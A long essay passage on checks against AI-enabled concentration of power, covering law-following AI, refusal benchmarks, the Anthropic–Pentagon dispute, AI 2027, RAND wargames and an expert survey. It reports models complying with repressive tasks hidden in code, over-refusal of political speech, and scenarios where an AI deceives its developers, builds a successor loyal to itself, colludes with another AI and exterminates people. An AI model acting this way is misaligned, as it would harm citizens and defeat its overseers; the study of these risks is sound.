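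Anthropic's safety policy shows how easily a company can change a voluntary rule. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may only let a less careful one overtake it. But the pledge was supposed to hold even when it was hard to keep, and competition was always going to be the main pressure to break it.

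### Checks on heads of government

A legislature could require several institutions to approve the most dangerous uses of AI, such as sending robots against people inside the country. The rules for launching American nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. Two officers have to act together to launch a missile, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president can order the launch without anyone else's approval.

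A better rule would require approval from people the president did not choose. Suppose three officials must all approve an order, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an illegal one. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.1 per cent. If the president picked all three for their loyalty, the second and third add almost no protection. The rule would also have to cover replacing the AI system, because otherwise the president could install one that carried out orders without anybody's approval.

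Such a rule would slow a country's defence. A legislature could let the president act alone in an emergency and require the others to confirm the order within a few days. This is probably necessary, but a coup can be over in a day, so the exception should not cover the use of force against the country's own citizens or institutions.

Courts and legislatures could also have AI as capable as the president's. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). AI could help a congressional committee find out what a federal department was doing with its own AI. But access arranged by an executive agency depends on that agency's willingness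 to continue it, and courts with capable AI would still need others to carry out their judgments.

### AI that obeys the law before its user

These checks all depend on people acting in time. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes building a check into the AI itself, so that advanced AI agents refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A driver who helps his employer rob a bank is guilty too, and the law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey it. An AI agent doesn't fear prison, so its developers would have to build in obedience to the law.

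Existing law may not prohibit enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or enormous scale. An officer who reads one stranger's public posts does little damage, but an AI system that read everyone's could identify most of a government's critics. Many laws also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply them to a machine.

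The more serious objection is that a ruler can rewrite the law. On 28 February 1933, the day after the fire at the German parliament, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties and let the police detain people without trial. In March, parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without parliamentary approval. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, because they were under arrest, in hiding or barred. An AI system that obeyed the law might have refused to help detain the deputies in early February but helped by March. After the vote, it would have had very few reasons to refuse the government's orders.

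The best reply is that changing the law takes time, happens in public and requires other people's help. A president whose robots would not storm the legislature would have to win over, replace or frighten enough legislators to change the law, and the opposition could see him doing it. This is a real improvement on a coup that takes one night. But the need to change the law offers little protection where the ruler already controls the legislature and the courts, and none in the many countries where repression is already legal.

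Developers could go further and build AI that kept enforcing certain principles, such as regular elections, even if a new law abolished them. But if the developer chose these principles and decided when a law violated them, a private company would have a veto over legislation. A better option would be to take the principles from the country's constitution and let courts interpret them, though this works only while the courts are independent.

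### What Anthropic wants Claude to refuse

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, a comparison that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes. They hope Claude would similarly obstruct an illegitimate seizure of power by refusing to help. To judge whether power is legitimate, they want Claude to consider whether it is gained fairly, whether it is accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and whether it is exercised openly.

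This covers more than illegal acts, since a ruler can act lawfully but illegitimately. But Claude is supposed to refuse openly, like a conscientious objector, without sabotage or resisting retraining. That is sensible while nobody can verify that a model's judgment is good, but it lets whoever controls the training remove the refusal. The document also applies only to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and an army might well use a specialised one.

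Anthropic can also amend the constitution. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make amendments difficult, because people will learn things that require changes. He is probably right, but a chief executive who wanted Claude's help to seize power could start by amending the constitution.

### Do models refuse?

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether five leading models resisted authoritarian requests. Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on historical methods of repression, such as using facial recognition to identify protest organisers. The requests had six levels of difficulty, from blunt questions to innocent-looking programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

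When Hall hid the request in a programming task, all five models complied almost every time, even though the surrounding code made the request's purpose plain. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour, and Claude added a logging feature to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. This is the most worrying result, because a government building such a system would naturally divide the work into small technical tasks. Hall used other AI models to grade the answers and had not yet compared a sample with human ratings, so the exact figures could change.

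Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on 768 requests in English. The requests asked for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's, without mentioning any particular means, or were controls that shifted nobody's power:

| What the user asks for | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
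| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something sensitive that does not shift power | 20.3% |

Models refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a society. Taking power is often legitimate, as when an opposition party wins an election, so these low refusal rates are less worrying than the differences between models. The strictest model refused about 35 per cent of the requests that shifted power and the most lenient about 1 per cent, so a user whom one model turns down can try a more lenient one.

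A good check on rulers would be strictest with people who are already powerful. When Martorell and colleagues pooled all the requests that shifted power, they found that models were somewhat more likely to refuse users who were already powerful, but they found no clear effect when they looked only at power grabs. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This could be useful in a ministry where AI systems instruct each other, unless the person in charge tells them to pose as humans.

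AI models sometimes refuse requests in ways that help rulers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models with political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request was about China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to help people organise than requests to help them express opinions, even when the organisers supported the government. This matches earlier findings about Chinese censors, who often tolerate criticism but suppress anything that might bring people together.

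The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports a test in which ten commercial models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about repressive places, compared with 14 per cent about freer ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) find that models routinely refuse to help people get round rules, including rules that are unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In a post comparing this finding with Hall's results, they argue that developers should train models to recognise when a rule has no real authority.

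A law-following AI that never helped anyone break the law would refuse to help dissidents in a dictatorship. One solution is to apply the strictest duty to follow the law to AI that acts for the state. A police robot should refuse an illegal order to arrest someone, but that does not mean a citizen's AI adviser should refuse to explain how to avoid an unjust censor.

None of these experiments can show what a model would do for its own developer. Hall points out that the head of a laboratory might be able to change the model at will, and no test of the public version would reveal the change.

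### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

A powerful customer can also demand fewer limits. The US Defense Department had used a special version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. Its terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in the contract; Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

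In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. When the company refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military.

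Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers freely, but not that it could impose sweeping penalties on one that disagreed with it.

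On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two cases involved different statutes. The statute in the California case applies only to an adversary who might commit sabotage or subversion, whereas the one in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target American companies that openly build safety limits into their products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

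The Defense Department can therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

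The Washington ruling could discourage companies from building limits into AI, because such limits may now count as a supply chain risk. If the ruling stands, a company that sold the department a model trained to refuse illegal orders might face that argument, unless a statute required the refusal. A limit that exists only in a contract depends on the customer's honesty.

The dispute also shows a drawback of having several suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Competition among suppliers protects a government from any one company's secret loyalty, but it also lets the government avoid any limit that only some suppliers insist on.

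### A company or an elected government?

The government argues that voters elect the president but not the head of Anthropic. If a company could decide which lawful operations its AI would support, it would have some control over the armed forces. Commanders would also have to worry that a system might refuse an order during a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that judges should be able to review national security claims, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

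This argument is strong against a company that intervenes in particular operations, but Anthropic denied ever having done so, and Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The worry about unpredictability applies to every supplier. During the Washington case, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model.

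Hall adds that a model cannot easily decide which requests to refuse, because it often cannot distinguish an ordinary official from a censor. Either might ask for help to "streamline content moderation workflows". If the model refused everything that could be misused, it would be useless for most legitimate government work.

The phrase "all lawful uses" is less neutral than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and people who do not know the government is watching them cannot easily challenge the surveillance in court. A supplier that can refuse to help is one more party whose agreement the government needs.

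It would be better for a legislature to settle both questions. Congress could ban the mass surveillance of Americans with AI, or authorise some of it under court supervision, and the limit would bind every supplier and every president until Congress changed it. Even OpenAI said in June 2026 that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, according to Fortune (2026). But legislatures are slow, and the president's party may control them. Until they act, it seems wise to let companies refuse and lose only the contract, because few will refuse if they can also lose most of their other customers.

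### Testing a check against the person at the top

A check may appear to work only because nobody powerful has tried to get round it. A company could test this by asking an executive to try to make an isolated copy of its best model serve him alone. He would keep his full authority, so he could order engineers to retrain the model, switch off its records or dismiss the evaluators. The company would measure how many people had to cooperate, how long it took, and whether anyone outside the company noticed. If he succeeded in an afternoon with the help of two engineers, the company's written rules would offer almost no protection.

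Auditors should face a similar test. Researchers could put secret loyalties into some models but not others, without telling the auditors which. They would have to use the best AI available to hide the loyalties, since a real plotter would do the same. An auditor who found nine in ten of the loyalties and rarely flagged a clean model would be worth trusting to check an army's systems.

A government could hold a drill in which a judge orders a partly automated system suspended while the minister in charge tries to keep it running. The drill should count as a failure if the system stops only because the minister gives in. It should also include an attempt to replace the system with one that ignores the judge. Leaders have little reason to volunteer for such tests, so legislatures should require them before paying for the system.

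## What scenarios, crisis games and expert surveys show

Governments can't hold drills with AI systems that nobody has built. To work out how people might behave once advanced AI arrives, researchers instead write scenarios, ask people to play officials in imaginary crises, and survey experts.

### What a scenario can do

Writing a scenario requires deciding who gives each order and who obeys it, which can expose assumptions that a general argument leaves out. Someone who thinks a committee could safely control superintelligence may not consider who appoints the members, or what happens if one of them tells the AI to spy on the others, until they have to write the scenario. Writing it may also reveal a chain of events that nobody had thought of.

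A scenario cannot show how likely its chain of events is. If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Each extra detail makes the story less likely, though usually more convincing. Because the author chooses every step, even a hundred scenarios that ended in tyranny would not be evidence that tyranny was likely.

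Writing several scenarios makes it easier to see which choices affect the outcome. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight that vary in how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. RAND intends them to stimulate policymakers' thinking, not as predictions. If only a few organisations can build AGI, power goes to whoever controls them, which might be the American government, the Chinese government or a company. If many can build it, smaller states and private groups may gain at the expense of both the United States and China. But centralisation alone does not determine who wins, and anyone writing a scenario in which the United States wins still has to specify who in the country controls the AI.

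### Who holds power in *AI 2027*

In the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and China's national project is only months behind. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest system is deceiving the company. As China catches up, a small committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits into two endings depending on their choice.

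In the race ending, the committee carries on. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain. The successor's advice is so good that officials let it run more and more of the economy and the armed forces. The United States and China build robot armies, then their AI systems negotiate a treaty that puts a jointly designed AI in charge of keeping the peace. The two systems have secretly agreed to divide the world's resources between themselves. In 2030 the joint AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The committee and the president formally hold power until near the end, but for a long time they have only approved what the AI proposed.

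The race ending depicts misalignment, so it has little bearing on AI that obeys its controllers. But concentration of power still contributes to the outcome, because the AI has to win the trust of only a few people.

In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, shuts down the deceptive system and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. To stay ahead of China in the meantime, the president makes other American companies give most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from about 20 to 50 per cent. Eventually the committee has a superintelligence that obeys it. Some members think about taking over the world, but the committee takes the AI's advice and uses the AI for everyone's benefit. The vice-president wins the 2028 presidential election.

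In this scenario, China has a superintelligence too, but it is secretly disloyal to the Chinese government. It agrees with the American AI to betray that government in return for resources in distant space. The Chinese government later falls in a bloodless coup, elections follow, and the United States leads a new world government.

In this ending, very little besides the committee's own restraint prevents a tyranny. The story assumes that no member persuades the engineers to make the AI secretly loyal to him, or that the others find out in time. The members must also be enough of rivals to watch each other, since otherwise they could agree to share power forever. They have to let the election go ahead and accept the result, although nobody outside the committee could force them to. The AI has to give advice that favours the public, and the members have to follow it even when they lose power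 by doing so.

The Apex scenario from 80,000 Hours begins similarly, but the executives come to dominate the council through its AI advisers. Both scenarios are coherent, and they differ mainly in whether the advisers are impartial and whether the council's members monitor each other, so these are the questions to investigate before anyone sets up such a council.

The slowdown ending avoids war through two further assumptions. The first is that China does not attack while the United States concentrates its computing power and prepares to pull ahead, even though a preventive war would be most tempting then. The second is that China's AI betrays China. If both countries' AI reliably obeyed its controllers, the secret deal would be impossible, and the United States would face a nuclear power with a loyal superintelligence of its own. The two governments would then have to reach a real bargain,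 or one of them would have to give way. *AI 2027* therefore doesn't show how a single leader could keep the peace if everyone had solved alignment.

Even the happy result would leave people with little protection if a later American president abused the world government. As Caplan feared, no independent country would be left to oppose it.

### *Intelligence Rising*

In a game, unlike a scenario, the author does not choose what everyone does. Players can surprise the designers and each other.

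Academics have been developing the game *Intelligence Rising* since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Usually four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. After 43 games over four years, the developers reported that the companies generally start to race. The companies tell governments how much they care about safety but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. The developers told Axios that they have become more concerned about this over time.

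TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That link is plausible, but the game is not independent evidence for it because the moderator supplied it. The decision to block the chips is more informative because the players made it.

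Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. If the same is true outside the game, the type shift problem applies here too, because a rival trying to predict American behaviour must consider both how strong American AI is and who will win the next election.

### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's exercises, players respond to a crisis that has already begun. The most relevant exercise here is Cyber Surprise. RAND's March 2026 report on it, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes six sessions held in 2025, in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in emergencies. RAND's exercises of this kind have 10 to 16 players, so the six sessions probably involved between 60 and 96 people.

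The players learn that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse software and repair its weaknesses. American spies start to lose access to Chinese networks as the system repairs the weaknesses they relied on. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, while others disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but does not prove it is responsible. The attacks might also come from an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or from somebody exploiting the confusion.

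Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use America's remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. But they did not know how capable LING MAO was, or even how far American developers had got with similar systems.

The players first became alarmed because LING MAO was repairing Chinese software. Buterin would want AI to do this kind of defensive work, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing helped American companies do it. But the United States had relied on the weaknesses in that software, so repairing them looked like a threat. A state that uses AI only to protect itself may therefore still provoke a rival. This is a reason to be less confident that strategies such as Rideout would reassure anyone, at least if carried out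 quickly and in secret.

However, the scenario's design pushed players towards escalation. Players were told that their access was disappearing, and in models of preventive war, a closing window of opportunity like this makes an early attack attractive. The exercise is good evidence that people recognise such a window and feel pressure to act, but it does not show how often one would occur.

Two related exercises suggest that players' beliefs matter as much as the facts they face. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs about a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted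 incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, so it would have been a terrible mistake for a government to have already retaliated against China.

Breakwater, another RAND game, is about the attack itself. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), it is designed to find out when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the speed of progress affect the risks they take, and what stabilises the competition. Burdette and Demelash tried to answer similar questions by reasoning about the variables, and a game could reveal a variable they had missed. RAND rightly describes the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

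Most of these exercises concern threats from outside the country. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers domestic threats, using 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players repeatedly worried that a few companies could resist oversight, capture the political process and concentrate wealth enough to destabilise democracy. They also saw a dilemma in the rivalry with China, and RAND says they found no easy answer to it. If the United States adopted AI fast enough to keep up, it might make its own society less stable, but if it slowed down, it might fall behind.

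### Can players stand in for leaders?

Smith and colleagues explain that RAND chooses players for their careers, experience and knowledge. An exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but do not have to imitate anyone who has held it. RAND can therefore run the exercise many times with different people, and uses it mainly to learn what information, capabilities and plans a government would want. It is less suitable for predicting whether a particular president would start a war.

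Real leaders usually have more than two hours, and they can change their minds. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike. After several days of argument, he chose a blockade. If the discussion had ended after two hours, the majority's advice would have pointed to war. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which may make them bolder than leaders. But leaders may fear losing office, which could make them bolder than players. So it is unclear whether the games exaggerate or understate the danger.

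The number of sessions is also small. If 60 per cent of groups like these would choose to escalate, all six groups in a set of six would do so about one time in 20. So even a unanimous result in six sessions would leave a lot of doubt about what a seventh group would do, let alone a real cabinet. More sessions of the same scenario would reduce this doubt but wouldn't show whether the scenario is realistic.

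In Cyber Surprise, all the players were on the American side and the designers wrote China's moves in advance. A game with two live teams can reveal misunderstandings that a script leaves out. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that Swaine helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing for combat. This suggests that a leading state may not be able to reassure its rivals by its behaviour alone.

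We can learn much less about tyranny from the games. The players in Cyber Surprise advised a president whose authority nobody questioned, and none of them played a general who had to decide whether to obey an illegal order. RAND could design a game about this fairly easily. One player would secretly try to stay in power after losing an election, and the others would play judges, officers, legislators and the head of an AI company. In half the runs, human soldiers would have to agree to each order, and in the other half, machines would carry out the orders. If the plotter won far more often in the runs with machines, that would be weak evidence that the need for human cooperation is an important protection, because the players would be guessing how soldiers behave.

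### A survey of 272 experts

Unlike scenarios and games, surveys can provide probabilities, although these are only the experts' opinions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets experts correct misunderstandings without pressure to agree with the most famous participants.

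The experts estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results by late 2030. They did this for a world in which governments and organisations carry on as usual, and again for one in which they take pragmatic precautions. The results that bear most on who controls AI are:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices do not change | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
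| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | More than 10% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | More than 10% | More than 10% |
| Power centralisation | More than 10% | More than 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | More than 10% |

Power centralisation was also among the five risks that the experts rated most severe. The experts seem to think precautions would reduce the danger from racing by more than it would take to bring the danger of centralised power below 10 per cent. One possible reason is that competitors can all gain from a rule that slows everyone down, whereas the people who would have to limit the concentration of power may be the ones acquiring that power. The experts considered developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the public most vulnerable to them.

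These figures are hard to compare with each other. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. They acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gave power centralisation a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may have been thinking of a permanent world dictatorship, or of a monopoly that cost its customers more than $100 billion.

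None of the categories in the table measures the chance of a war over AI. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers or states that release unsafe systems because they are racing. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers anyone who uses AI to cause harm, from a lone criminal to an army. A government that bombed a rival's data centre with ordinary missiles would not fit neatly into either category.

The experts disagreed more than the averages suggest. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the panel's average runs from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competitive dynamics and from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities, but individual answers can lie far outside these ranges. Individual experts were also unsure, giving substantial probability to moderate harm as well as to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures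 do show that worry about concentrated power is common among people who study AI, not only among the few who write about coups.

### Four distributions of control compared

The table below shows how each way of distributing control over AI could lead to oppression or war when AI obeys its controllers. None of the four distributions protects people whose work nobody needs, unless those people have other leverage. The last column gives the assumption that would most change the conclusion if it were false.

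| Who controls advanced AI | Route to oppression | Route to war | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | A few leaders no longer need soldiers or officials, and no other state can restrain them | Rivals attack before the lead becomes decisive | People inside the leading state can stop its leader from abusing the AI |
| Rival states | Each ruler uses AI against his own people, and the balance of power protects him from outsiders | A state that expects to fall behind turns to sabotage, and its rival retaliates | Power shifts slowly and visibly enough for states to keep adjusting their bargains |
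| Joint control | The member governments agree to repress their own people, or one member secretly captures the system | A member tries to seize or copy the system, and the others use force to stop it | Each member can verify whom the system obeys |
| Wide diffusion | Those with the most computing power dominate the rest, or a leader uses disorder to justify emergency powers | One of many controllers attacks, or a small group's attack draws in the great powers | Defence stays easier than attack, even against the least scrupulous users |
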